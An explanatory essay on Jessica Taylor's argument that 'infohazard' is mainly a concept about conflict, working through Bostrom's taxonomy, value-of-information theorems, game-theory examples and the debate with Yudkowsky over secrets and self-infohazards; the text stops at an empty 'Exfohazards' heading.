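# Jessica Taylor's argument that "infohazard" is mainly a concept about conflict

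## What did Jessica Taylor claim about the word "infohazard"?

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that true information will do harm if it spreads. The term comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued the ways that knowledge can hurt people. It has since become familiar on LessWrong, a web forum about human rationality and the risks of advanced AI. On 2 December 2021, Jessica Taylor published a post there titled *"Infohazard" is a predominantly conflict-theoretic concept*. She argued that true information does harm mostly where people's interests diverge, and that the prominence of the word is therefore a sign of conflict.

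Taylor was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, from 2015 to 2017, as she recounts in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She cross-posted the infohazard piece to LessWrong from her blog, Unstable Ontology. LessWrong's *Information Hazards* page, which collects the forum's posts on the subject, lists it with 45 points and 17 comments.

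### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the actual or potential spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Two of his examples show how different these two cases are.

Suppose a laboratory publishes the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Almost everyone who reads it is unharmed, but a reader with the equipment and the wish to do so could build the pathogen and release it, harming people who may never have seen the paper. Bostrom calls this a data hazard. Now suppose a friend lets slip how a film ends. The person who learns the ending is the one harmed, and nobody gains a weapon. Bostrom calls this a spoiler hazard. He gives the example of his father, who used to avoid the news so that he could watch a football match later, and his grandfather, who had seen the match live and could not help hinting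 at the result.

Both cases are infohazards in Bostrom's sense. He excludes harm from false information and declines to estimate how common or serious the harms are. He also observes that whether something is a hazard can depend on whose side one takes. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, that may be good overall, but the leak is an information hazard for the criminal. Taylor's argument largely generalises that remark.

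### Conflict theory and mistake theory

The other half of Taylor's title comes from *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, an essay that Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 24 January 2018. Alexander took the distinction between conflict theorists and mistake theorists from a commenter called no_bear_so_low. In Alexander's account, a mistake theorist thinks of politics as medicine. The state is ill, the citizens are doctors arguing over the diagnosis, and better evidence and open debate will help them find the cure. A conflict theorist thinks of politics as war between blocs with different interests. Debate matters much less to a conflict theorist, who thinks the two sides already understand each other well enough and want different things.

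Alexander thought that both views could be partly true, and that mistake theory was probably more helpful in general. In a later Astral Codex Ten essay, *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, he defined conflict theory more narrowly, as the belief that political disagreements come from clashes of material interest, and rejected the simple versions of it. Taylor uses the term more broadly. Her use is closer to LessWrong's *Conflict vs Mistake* page, which contrasts people who are bad at achieving common goals with adversaries whose goals are incompatible. A conflict in this sense doesn't have to involve money or wicked people, so two honest firms bidding for the same contract are in conflict.

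### The thesis

Taylor finds it easy to think of cases where true information causes harm when people's interests diverge. For example, a burglar learns when a homeowner will be away, or a firm learns its rival's production method. She finds it hard to construct such cases when everyone wants the same outcome, and calls the ones that exist "weirder edge cases". From this difference, she infers that the importance of the concept "infohazard" is Bayesian evidence of misaligned interests, which conflict theory would model better than mistake theory.

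"Bayesian evidence" has an exact meaning. An observation E is evidence for a hypothesis C if E is more likely when C is true than when it is false. Let C be "interests diverge here" and let E be "people here treat infohazards as an important idea". Bayes' rule, written in odds, then gives

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)].

Taylor claims that the ratio in the first bracket is greater than one. She doesn't say how much greater, which matters a great deal. If an observer started with odds of one to four on conflict, a probability of 20 per cent, a ratio of three would raise the odds to three to four, or about 43 per cent. The observer would still think conflict less likely than not.

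Taylor is suspicious when people justify withholding information from others as protecting them, but she writes that such justifications "aren't always false". She does not claim that people who talk about infohazards are usually making excuses for keeping others in the dark. The conflict also need not be between the person who gives the warning and the person who hears it. For example, a virologist who refuses to publish a genome for fear of a poisoner is open about a conflict of interests between the poisoner and everyone else. Taylor reserves the charge of *concealed* conflict mainly for the narrower case in which somebody tells a listener that the listener would be worse off for knowing, which she calls a self-infohazard.

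The virologist example also shows a limit of the inference. Staff at a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens will often use the word even if they get on well and trust each other. Heavy use of "infohazard" may therefore be good evidence of a conflict somewhere, but very little evidence of where it is. Locating the conflict requires asking who would use the information and against whom, which is how Taylor recommends modelling it.

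### Two ways of using the word

Taylor noticed that people say "infohazard" in two different tones. In serious settings, they use it to suggest that talking openly about certain topics could have terrible consequences, up to the destruction of the world. That thought justifies gathering the information into what she calls "a small inner ring". In casual settings, such as some Twitter posts she gives as examples, the word is almost an advertisement. It refers to something that other people don't want you to know, which is exciting in the way occult lore is and might give you an advantage over those who don't know it. Taylor compares the appeal to that of mind control and wizardry, and to that of the SCP wiki, a collaborative horror-fiction site with stories about ideas that are dangerous to know or impossible to remember.

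She explains the playful use as a reaction to the solemn one. If someone with opposed interests does not want you to learn a fact, their reluctance is a reason to think you would gain by learning it. She relates this to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws attention to it. Bostrom had made much the same point ten years earlier. He warned that clumsy suppression often backfires because an adversary will infer that the hidden idea is valuable, and he cited *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Although Bostrom introduced the concept of an infohazard, he was also wary of restricting information. He noted that policies that do so have often served special interests, and quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that among people who work with secrets, access to deeper ones brings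 higher status.

This part of the post is weak evidence for the thesis. Taylor offers a handful of tweets and doesn't attempt to collect a sample, and the thrill of forbidden knowledge has simpler explanations. People enjoy ghost stories, for example, without believing that anyone is hiding something from them. She does show that the word can imply a claim about who should be allowed to know things, which a neutral term for a kind of risk would not.

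### The count of Bostrom's types

Taylor claims that harm from true information clusters where interests diverge, and she first supports this with Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards. She lists 33 of his types and tags each one based on its definition or the discussion next to it in the paper. Some of the tags contain "non-VNM". A VNM agent, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, maximises expected utility, and Taylor uses "non-VNM" for harms that depend on people failing to do so.

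Taylor tags the attention hazard, for example, as adversarial. This is the risk of pointing people towards an especially potent idea that is already public, and Bostrom describes an "adversary" searching for the best way to do damage. She also tags the information asymmetry hazard as adversarial. Bostrom explains it with the market for used cars, in which sellers know which cars are bad, buyers suspect the worst and offer little, and owners of good cars stay away. She tags the unveiling hazard, in which people stop cooperating once they can see too much of the future, as a misalignment of interests. Bostrom's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation unravels when the players learn how many rounds remain. She tags the spoiler hazard as "non-VNM, non-adversarial" and notes that it is unclear whether spoilers are a problem on net.

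Her totals differ slightly from what her own tags add up to:

| Taylor's tag | Total she gives | Total from her tags | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 12 | 12 | data, attention, information asymmetry |
| Includes adversarial situations | 5 | 6 | norm, embarrassment, artificial intelligence |
| Ambiguously adversarial | 2 | 2 | evocation, distraction and temptation |
| Misaligned interests | 2 | 2 | unveiling, de-biasing |
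| Remaining types | 12 | 11 | spoiler, role model, biasing |

The miscount most likely comes from the embarrassment hazard, which she tags as both non-VNM and including adversarial situations, but seems to have counted with the remainder. The error does not matter, because 21 of the 33 types involve an actual or possible clash of interests by her figures, and 22 do by the recount.

Taylor's omission of the development hazard, the risk that progress in some field will create capabilities with bad consequences, matters more. Bostrom's text defines 34 types, though his summary table has 33 because it leaves out the robot hazard, which Taylor includes. Adding one type would hardly change the proportions, but this one has the highest stakes. Bostrom defines it as independent of any existing competitive context, and includes in it the dangers that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced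 AI pose to humanity as a whole. Taylor would also have had trouble tagging it, because some of the harms he has in mind are deliberate abuses, which would fit her thesis well, while others are severe accidents or the side effects of welcome advances such as lower infant mortality, which would not.

There are arguments both for and against Taylor's tags. Bostrom supports several of the early ones, since he says in passing that his examples up to that point had "focused on adversarial situations". But she tags the information infrastructure failure hazard as plainly adversarial because its definition mentions cyber attacks, although it also covers accidental malfunction. The tag "includes adversarial situations" is looser still. She applies it to the norm hazard, under which Bostrom discusses corruption and counterfeiting but also the convention of driving on one side of the road, where drivers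 only want to agree. Alexander complained that conflict theory becomes meaningless if the mere existence of propaganda about an issue is enough to qualify, and a category this wide runs a similar risk.

The remaining eleven of the 33 types make up a third of the catalogue, which is a lot for edge cases. Taylor's notes contain a reply. She marks five as ambiguous on net and says that two others give no strong reason to withhold relevant information. That leaves the biasing, neuropsychological, psychological reaction and belief-constituted value hazards. The reply is reasonable for spoilers and disappointments, which people often choose to risk. It is much less convincing for the role model hazard, which Bostrom illustrates with studies linking press reports of prominent suicides to copycat deaths. Those deaths can occur without an adversary, and it is hard to see what offsets them.

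A tally like this can't settle how often true information harms people who share a goal. Bostrom's types overlap, but Taylor counts each one separately. He sorts hazards both by how the information travels and by what it does, so a stolen weapon design can be both a data hazard and an enemy hazard. He was also trying to draw attention to neglected risks, not to sample them, and writers who want a vivid example often choose one with a villain. Taylor concedes that counting examples "isn't a particularly strong argument", because a biased process may have picked them. She therefore turns to theory, starting with a standard result on the value of information, that an ideally rational agent can never expect to lose by learning something.

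## Can true information harm people who want the same thing?

### Why an ideal agent wants to know

The theorem concerns one person facing one decision. She doesn't know the state of the world, w, but gives each possible state a probability P(w). She must choose an action a, and the result is worth u(w, a) to her. If she chooses now, the best she can expect is

V(before) = max over a of Σ_w P(w) u(w, a).

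Suppose that she can first observe some fact o, for free. She will revise her probabilities to P(w | o) and then pick the action that is best in the light of them. She can't tell in advance which fact she will observe, so she averages over the possibilities:

V(after) = Σ_o P(o) max over a of Σ_w P(w | o) u(w, a).

To compare V(before) and V(after), let a* be the action she would have chosen without looking. She can still take a* whatever she observes, so she expects the action she picks to do at least as well. If she took a* every time, her average utility would be Σ_o P(o) Σ_w P(w | o) u(w, a*). This equals V(before), because Σ_o P(o) P(w | o) is P(w). V(after) therefore can't be lower than V(before). Taylor's proof makes the same comparison in one step, using the fact that an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages.

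Suppose a walker faces a one-half chance of rain. Taking an umbrella yields 6 units of utility in any weather, and leaving it at home yields 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Without a forecast, the walker does better to take the umbrella, because leaving it averages only 5. With a free and perfect forecast, the walker gets 10 on dry days and 6 on wet ones, an average of 8, so the forecast is worth 2. A forecast that is right only 55 per cent of the time would be worth nothing but would do no harm, because leaving the umbrella at home after hearing "dry" would average 5.5, and the walker would still take it.

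The theorem is about expectations, so a true fact can still mislead in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines a day that is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so someone who knows only these odds stays in. Suppose it is windy, but she learns only that it isn't raining. Going out now averages 10, so she goes out, gets 6, and ends up 2 worse off. Finding out whether it was raining was still worthwhile in expectation, because she would get an average of 10 two times in three and 8 otherwise, or about 9.3 overall. A friend who knew it was windy could have prevented her loss by not telling her that it wasn't raining, or equally well by telling her about the wind.

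The usual source for the theorem is *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), a three-page note by the statistician I. J. Good. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on a lot of evidence to an equally correct one based on a little. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the result back further, through Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930.

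### What the proof takes for granted

In the proof, knowing a fact affects only the choice of action, but real knowledge often has other effects. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and prefers the novel for its suspense. If she finds out who the villain is, the novel loses its appeal and she settles for the biography, so she is better off choosing without knowing. The proof fails here because learning the fact changes the value of one of the actions.

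Taylor labels spoilers "non-VNM", but a reader who avoids them to preserve suspense can satisfy all of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because the axioms don't limit what she may care about. Someone at risk of an incurable inherited disease can be just as coherent in declining a genetic test so as to enjoy the years before any symptoms. Taylor's claim that self-infohazards are impossible in the ideal case is true only of agents whose utility doesn't depend on what they know.

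People also depart from the axioms in the proper sense. Bostrom lists avoiding research bias among the accepted reasons for cultivating ignorance. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them know who has had the drug. Everyone involved may want an accurate answer. An ideal reasoner could learn who had the drug and correct for it, but doctors can't reliably keep their hopes out of their assessments. Blinding is routine in medicine, so it is hardly a weird edge case. But it does little to hide an ulterior motive, because the researchers are restricting their own access to the information and can look up who had the drug once the trial is over.

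Some philosophers doubt that maximising expected utility is the right standard. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who will say only that the chance of rain is between 30 and 60 per cent. Taylor acknowledges that utility theory may be substantially false of humans, and leaves revising it to others.

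Her phrase "weirder edge cases" does fit another of Schwarz's examples. A psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she predicts you will take, so you can expect to get the dollar if you choose without help. A friend then offers you a note naming the box with the dollar, and you are 90 per cent confident that the note is right. Schwarz assumes that you follow causal decision theory, and so consider only what your choice will cause. If you read the note, you will therefore follow it and expect only 90 cents. Nobody in the example wishes you ill, but it is hard to think of a real situation like it.

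### Two friends and two coffee shops

Taylor next asks whether several people with the same utility function could all end up worse off because some of them learned something. In her example, Alice and Bob want to meet for coffee but can't contact each other. The only shop they know nearby is Carol's, so both go there. Then Derek, who owns another shop, advertises it on a billboard that they both see.

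Suppose meeting is worth 10 to each of them and missing each other is worth 0. Before the billboard goes up, each can expect 10. If Derek's shop is as good as Carol's and each now picks at random, they meet half the time and each can expect only 5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, would call this a group infohazard. The theorem doesn't apply to Alice and Bob because it covers a single decision-maker. For Alice, Bob's choice is part of the state of the world, and the billboard has made it harder to predict.

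Taylor has doubts about the example. If Derek's shop were clearly better, say worth 14, Alice and Bob would both go there and gain 4. If it were clearly worse, both would ignore it. So Derek could predict that he would do harm only if he knew the two shops were about equally good. She adds that if he kept quiet only in that case, his silence would signal that his shop was about as good as Carol's. This second doubt is weaker, because Alice and Bob can't infer anything from Derek's silence unless they already know he has a shop, and in the example they don't.

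Game theorists have a better reply, which is that Alice and Bob can still go to Carol's after seeing the billboard. Ignoring it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither of them gains by changing plans alone. If they had agreed beforehand to stick with Carol's, the news would not have hurt them. The same is true of any common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same payoff. Players can always agree to act as if they knew less, and the best feasible payoff is also an equilibrium payoff, as *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) notes.

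In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) prove something close to a formal version of Taylor's thesis. They show that information is reliably harmless only when the players agree on the best outcome. If one outcome is best for every player, it is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium the players could reach with less information is better for any of them. For any range of possible payoffs in which no single outcome is best for everyone, there is a game with those payoffs in which some player does better in an equilibrium with less information than in any equilibrium with more.

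That strongly supports Taylor, but the theorem guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists. Alice and Bob may not find it, since they can't call each other to agree on a rule. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) reports that players can have reason to refuse information even in coordination games, where one would expect public news to help. Colleagues who talk every day can settle on a convention in advance, so harm of the coffee-shop kind should be rarer inside a close-knit organisation than among strangers.

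### When interests diverge

Harm is much easier to find in a contest. In Taylor's example, Alice is playing the strategy video game StarCraft against Bob and building a large force of units called zerglings. Bob can prepare for the attack if he finds out. If this cuts Alice's chance of winning from 60 per cent to 40, it raises Bob's from 40 to 60. The game is zero-sum, so Alice's expected loss from Bob's information equals his expected gain. Taylor finds it "somewhat strange" to call this an information hazard, since Bob is better off for knowing. She thinks it more natural to say that Alice benefits from an information asymmetry.

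In games that are not zero-sum, information can also hurt the player who receives it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) illustrates this with two firms deciding how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If neither firm can see the other's decision, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If the second firm can see the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first firm takes advantage of this by producing 6. The second firm's best response is to produce 3, which brings the price to 3. The first firm then earns 18 and the second earns 9, which is 7 less than it earned when it couldn't see the first firm's output.

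The second firm would have lost nothing by looking in secret, because the damage comes from the first firm knowing that the second will look. Accordingly, Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* finds that relaxing the assumption of common knowledge can make the value of information non-negative again. Taylor makes a similar point about people whom a regime persecutes for knowing too much, who are endangered by other people's knowledge of what they know.

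A textbook example about insurance is harder to classify. Two workers know that one of them is about to lose their job, but not which one. They agree to split the remaining wage of 100. If the utility of an income is its square root, each can count on a utility of about 7.1. Before they sign anything, a well-meaning outsider announces who will lose the job. The worker who is safe no longer has a reason to share, so one ends up with a utility of 10 and the other with 0. If the workers knew beforehand that the announcement was coming, each would expect a utility of only 5, so both would want to prevent it. Taylor can fairly count this as a case of diverging interests, but the information created the conflict rather than exposing one that the workers were concealing from each other.

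### Honest disagreement

A commenter on Taylor's post suggested that agents with the same goals, or utility function, could still create infohazards for one another if they had different priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence. The same might happen if one agent mistook the other for an adversary, or if one could send the other evidence for only one side of a question. Taylor accepted the point about priors, but replied that different priors "largely have the same effects as different utility functions", especially when they concern predictions that are hard to test.

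Her reply is based on how expected utility is calculated. Each outcome's utility is multiplied by its probability, so a larger probability can affect a decision as much as a larger stake. Suppose that two colleagues, Ana and Ben, both value publishing a result at 10 if no harm follows and at −100 if it does. Ana puts the chance of harm at 5 per cent and calculates an expected utility of 4.5 from publishing. Ben puts the chance at 20 per cent and gets −12. Ben will act like someone who accepts Ana's 5 per cent but values the harm at −400 and the benefit at about 8.4.

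The equivalence holds for a single choice on fixed beliefs, but it can fail once Ana and Ben start talking. If Ben has read an accident report that Ana hasn't, he can show it to her, and she will probably change her estimate. If they differed in values, they might still disagree after sharing any number of reports. This is much of what separates mistake theory from conflict theory. Treating different beliefs as if they were different interests therefore makes Taylor's thesis harder to refute but less informative, because mistake theorists had always been talking about people with different beliefs. Her argument is stronger for predictions that are hard to test, since the evidence may not arrive in time for Ana and Ben to agree.

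Disagreement is more dangerous when any one person can act alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories independently make the same discovery and all want what is best for the world. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging this. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If publication required six votes out of ten, the chance would be about one in 7,000.

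Ideal agents who understood the situation could largely avoid the curse. A laboratory's decision to publish matters only if the other nine have held back, and their restraint is a reason for it to doubt its own optimism. Real researchers may not know how many others face the same choice, or may trust their own judgement too much. The curse explains why well-meaning people release too much, but not why the release does harm. If the harm comes from a terrorist who reads the paper, it still involves a conflict, though not one between the laboratories.

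### Carelessness

Another exchange in the comments describes a case in which information could do harm without anyone intending it. It is about gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen to give it new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. A commenter thought the real problem was that knowledge of how to do such experiments had reached researchers in China who did not regard airborne spread of coronaviruses as a danger. According to the commenter, they therefore worked at biosafety level 2, which doesn't protect effectively against airborne infection. The commenter argued that Bostrom and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had worried about the wrong danger, which was that researchers would publish the sequence of a virus and somebody evil would synthesise it.

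Another participant objected that there could be more than one problem. The first commenter agreed that malicious use mattered, but did not think it central, since nobody had carried out such an attack. The criticism of FHI was too sweeping, because the institute had warned in a 2016 paper that even a very low probability of an accident could be unacceptable given the harm a pandemic would do. The underlying point holds whether or not a laboratory accident caused the covid-19 pandemic. The alleged carelessness was not confined to China. *More dodging and deflecting*, a newsletter article from the campaign group Biosafety Now, faults the New York Times for criticising a Chinese group that worked with a coronavirus at too low a biosafety level without mentioning an American group that had done the same.

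Suppose a researcher learns a technique that makes an experiment possible. The experiment would produce 10 units of benefit, but a leak would do 1,000 units of harm. The researcher puts the chance of a leak at one in a thousand, expects a net gain of 9, and goes ahead. If the chance is really one in ten, the experiment has an expected value of −90. Without the technique, the researcher could not run the experiment. Teaching it therefore makes everyone worse off in expectation, even though the information is true and the researcher wants what everyone else wants.

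One good reply for Taylor is that the researcher lacked information, and that a colleague who passed on the evidence about airborne spread along with the technique would have done no harm. This is right, and it counts against secrecy as a remedy. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum about biological information hazards, warn that when people shut down discussion without giving reasons, dangerous ideas can spread through "well intentioned ignorance". But people often pass on techniques without the warnings, and recipients may not believe a warning they do receive.

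The other reply is that the carelessness may be self-interested. A scientist who publishes an impressive experiment gets the credit, while most of the people a leak would kill have never heard of the experiment. If the scientist cuts corners for that reason, their interests do conflict with everyone else's, and the case fits Taylor's argument. Real accidents probably involve both self-interest and honest misjudgment. Still, laboratory workers are usually the first people a leak would infect, and people misjudge risks even when their own lives are at stake.

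Carelessness is therefore the strongest counterexample to the claim that true information rarely harms people who want the same thing. The coffee shop is contrived, spoilers are trivial, and the unilateralist's curse requires some further source of harm. In a careless experiment with a powerful technique, an honest mistake could do as much harm as any enemy could. Such an experiment also falls under the development hazard, the type missing from Taylor's count. A virologist who calls a technique an infohazard may fear a well-meaning colleague who poorly understands the risks.

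## When is a claim that information is too dangerous to share suspect?

### "For your own good"

The virologist in the last example withholds a technique to protect third parties. Taylor is more suspicious of people who withhold information from someone and say it is for that person's own benefit. Suppose A refuses to share information with B and says it would hurt B. A would do and say this whether A was protecting B or holding on to an advantage. B could normally find out which by looking at the evidence, but A won't show it.

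Taylor's main example is a cult leader who tells followers that they aren't ready for certain teachings. The followers would need those teachings to judge the leader's claims, including the claim that they are better off not knowing them, so the leader is "effectively unaccountable". Taylor sees something similar in priests who know the historical criticism of the Bible but leave it out of their sermons, and in parents who lie to children to preserve their innocence. She thinks withholding information is usually, but not always, bad for the people who are denied it. Whoever withholds it takes over decisions the other person can no longer make well, much as a zookeeper does for the animals, and that requires a lot of trust.

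Taylor also points out that A must have decided to learn the information. She has "rarely, if ever" heard of an A who regretted it. If A was glad to know but says B would suffer, A must think B is weaker. Taylor suspects A often holds this view because it is convenient.

This second argument is weaker. A friend who learned a film's ending by watching it can be glad to know it and still avoid spoiling it for you. The result of a genetic test may be hard on the patient but not on the doctor, who won't have to live with the disease. It is also not so unusual to regret learning something. Allen Liu and Writer, in a February 2025 script for the video channel Rational Animations, give "anything you've read on the internet that you wish you hadn't" as an everyday example of information that harms the person who knows it.

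Taylor notes that Bostrom lists disappointment among the hazards of information, yet spends much of his time thinking about nuclear war and AI killing everyone. She infers that he prefers to know disappointing things. A commenter replied that this assumes Bostrom isn't avoiding something even more disappointing, consciously or not. The commenter is right, because we can't see what Bostrom chose not to study. Thinking about catastrophes is also his job, and he may find it useful without finding it pleasant.

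### Asking who loses

Taylor observes that people who openly distrust each other rarely talk about self-infohazards. A company tries to learn as much as it can about its rivals while telling them as little as possible. If it worries that some of its information is misleading, it gathers more and cross-checks. Courts do keep some evidence from juries, such as evidence the police obtained improperly. But Taylor says they do this mainly to be fair to the defendant and to discourage the police from breaking the rules, not to protect the jurors.

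The closest business example she knows of is a large technology company, which she doesn't name, that forbids its engineers to read the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The company's lawyers read it and write guidelines for the engineers. According to Taylor, the company could not obey the law as literally written and still provide its service. Engineers tend to read rules literally, so the text would get in their way. The policy also protects the company from prosecutors, who could one day call the engineers as witnesses. An engineer who has never read the law can't testify that the company knowingly broke it. The policy may also harm customers who care about privacy.

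For any supposed infohazard, Taylor recommends working out who gains and who loses if the information stays hidden. If you fear that someone will misuse it, identifying them may let you write it up so that it reaches other readers first. If there is no conflict, you should be able to explain how the information would harm a person with no adversary. She expects people to offer that explanation too readily, because those who are concealing a conflict will prefer it.

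Taylor adds the poker saying that if you can't tell who at the table is the sucker, it's you. People who keep track of a conflict tend to do better in it, so not knowing who is losing is some evidence that you are. But the evidence is weak, because someone in their first week at a laboratory won't know who loses from its secrets, whether or not they are the one losing.

### How far the claim should move B

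The earlier odds calculation applies here too, with "hidden conflict between A and B" as the hypothesis. Suppose the leaders of 100 groups keep something from their members, and in 20 of those groups they are hiding a conflict of interest. Suppose also that the leaders say the secrecy is for the members' own good in 60 per cent of those 20 groups and in 20 per cent of the other 80. Members will then hear the claim in 12 groups with a hidden conflict and 16 without one. A member who hears it should raise the probability of hidden conflict from 20 per cent to 12/28, the same 43 per cent as before. If honest and dishonest leaders were equally likely to make the claim, the probability would stay at 20 per cent.

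Taylor thinks an innocent explanation becomes harder to believe as such claims pile up. Two independent claims of this strength would raise the probability to about 69 per cent, and three to about 87. But claims from the same group are seldom independent. A group with one strict rule about secrecy will issue many warnings, so the tenth adds little evidence to the first. Groups can also adopt strict rules without any ulterior motive, and the more often they do, the weaker the evidence such claims provide of one. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), whose writer came to AI alignment in favour of such rules and turned against them after seeing them in practice, attributes the problems to "natural social and epistemic dynamics" and not bad intentions.

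A's response to a challenge can be better evidence than A's original claim. Suppose B asks A to show the information to a doctor or friend whom B trusts. If 80 per cent of protective As would agree but only 20 per cent of self-serving As would, then agreement would lower the probability of hidden conflict from 43 per cent to about 16 per cent, and refusal would raise it to 75 per cent.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a formal check of this kind for researchers who withhold results. Navaie worries that an exception for infohazards could otherwise become "a cover for selective opacity". A committee that includes an independent reviewer would have to write down who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Its members would sign a public log entry saying they had withheld something. Anyone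 could appeal, and at least half the people hearing the appeal would have to be new to the case. The committee would have to name the adversary, as Taylor advises. But it would not have to record who loses because of the restriction, and a committee made up partly of insiders could easily overlook that.

### A conflict with whom?

Navaie is mostly concerned with information that could help someone harm other people. The conflict behind a warning about such information is often not between A and B, as with the virologist who won't publish a genome, and B then learns little about A from the warning. Suppose a chemist refuses to tell her neighbour how to make a nerve agent. She is about as likely to refuse a neighbour she likes as one she is working against, so if he thought there was a 20 per cent chance that she was working against him, her refusal shouldn't change his estimate. If she tells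 everyone else in the street, he has more reason to suspect that she is, though she may only think that he talks too much.

Taylor's points that A could be taking advantage of B and that A chose to learn the information are therefore strongest for self-infohazards. A vaccine designer may need to know how a virus spreads and can consistently hope that few others find out, because the designer never said that this knowledge harms the person who has it.

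*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a post whose author names Taylor as its main influence, drops these distinctions. It starts from the rule that nothing can be all that dangerous if everybody knows how it works. It concludes that a secret shared by a few people is "basically just a power play", and that anyone who learns of such a secret must broadcast it, after some sort of responsible disclosure to the local government. The starting rule is wrong, because information can still be dangerous once it is public. Liu and Writer recount that in the 1990s someone anonymously published online a simpler method of making fentanyl. Illegal laboratories used it to produce much more of the drug, which contributed to a wave of fatal overdoses.

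### Secrets and self-infohazards

In a comment on Taylor's post, Yudkowsky objected to her vocabulary. He wrote that there is already a word for information that A would rather B didn't know because it would help B and harm A, and "that word is 'secret'". He wanted to save "infohazard" for the rarer and more interesting case in which learning a truth harms the person or group that learns it.

Taylor replied that Bostrom's definition includes what Yudkowsky calls secrets, and that she had introduced "self-infohazard" for information that harms the person who knows it. She invited Yudkowsky to propose a different taxonomy if he disagreed. She later added that Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director when she worked there, had often used "infohazard" for potentially dangerous technological secrets. She had no reason to think that knowing these secrets would have harmed anyone at MIRI on net, so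 Bostrom was not the only one to use the term broadly.

She is right about Bostrom. He counts it as a hazard when a rival applicant knows more and gets the job, although the rival means no harm and is better off for knowing. But Yudkowsky was recommending a meaning, which matters for Taylor's thesis. If anything A hides from B to B's disadvantage is a secret rather than an infohazard, Taylor loses most of the examples that make "infohazard" look like a concept about conflict. Her suspicion of self-infohazards still applies, though, because it is about people who claim that the information would harm the listener. Yudkowsky's narrower meaning keeps that use of the word, which is the one Taylor trusts least.

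Yudkowsky clarified what he meant by harm in another exchange in the comments. A commenter suggested that the Puritans of colonial Massachusetts had believed a woman could not conceive without an orgasm, and asked whether the truth was an infohazard for them, since learning it might have made them care less about women's pleasure. Yudkowsky said no, because information is an infohazard only if people do worse by their own standards after learning it, and Puritans who valued pleasure could go on pursuing it. His answer treats the Puritans as a single agent, though the commenter had noted that the loss would fall on about half of the group. Asking who loses, as Taylor does, would have shown that if husbands stopped bothering and wives minded, the wives lost because of what their husbands had learned.

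### The antimatter game

Yudkowsky's example of a group infohazard comes from his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which wizards can transfigure one substance into another. If they could make antimatter this way, any of them could cause an enormous explosion. Yudkowsky argued that if all wizards knew this, it would harm all wizards.

The example can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma with illustrative payoffs. While nobody knows the spell, two rival wizards live in peace and each gets a payoff of 3. Once both know it, each must decide whether to arm. The first number in each cell of the table is the first wizard's payoff.

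| | Second wizard refrains | Second wizard arms |
|---|---|---|
| **First wizard refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First wizard arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first wizard does better by arming whether the second refrains (5 instead of 3) or arms (1 instead of 0). The second wizard faces the same choice, so both arm and each gets 1, which is 2 less than they would have got without learning the spell.

The game supports Taylor's main claim. The wizards agree that mutual ignorance is better than mutual armament, but each would most like to be the only one with the weapon. Unlike Alice and Bob in the coffee shop example, who wanted the same thing and failed to coordinate, the wizards know how to keep the peace but fail because each gains by breaking it.

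Taylor writes that there are generally losers when information is hidden, but in this example neither wizard loses if the spell is hidden from both. Even so, a secret that benefits everyone can put its keeper in the position of Taylor's A. If the first wizard discovers the spell and keeps it from the second for the sake of peace, the first can get 5 by arming, which would leave the second with 0. The second does well only if the first can be trusted, and has no way to check that.

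Yudkowsky added that secrets exist among rational agents, whereas individual and group infohazards exist only among "causal decision theorists, humans, and other such weird creatures". In this game, causal decision theorists arm. Yudkowsky prefers a decision theory under which two wizards who know they reason identically should treat their choices as linked. Each would then compare getting 3 if both refrain with getting 1 if both arm, and would refrain, so the spell would do no harm. Real people can't count on everyone refraining. If each of 1,000 wizards independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of refraining, there would be only about a 37 per cent chance that they all did.

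### Exfohazards

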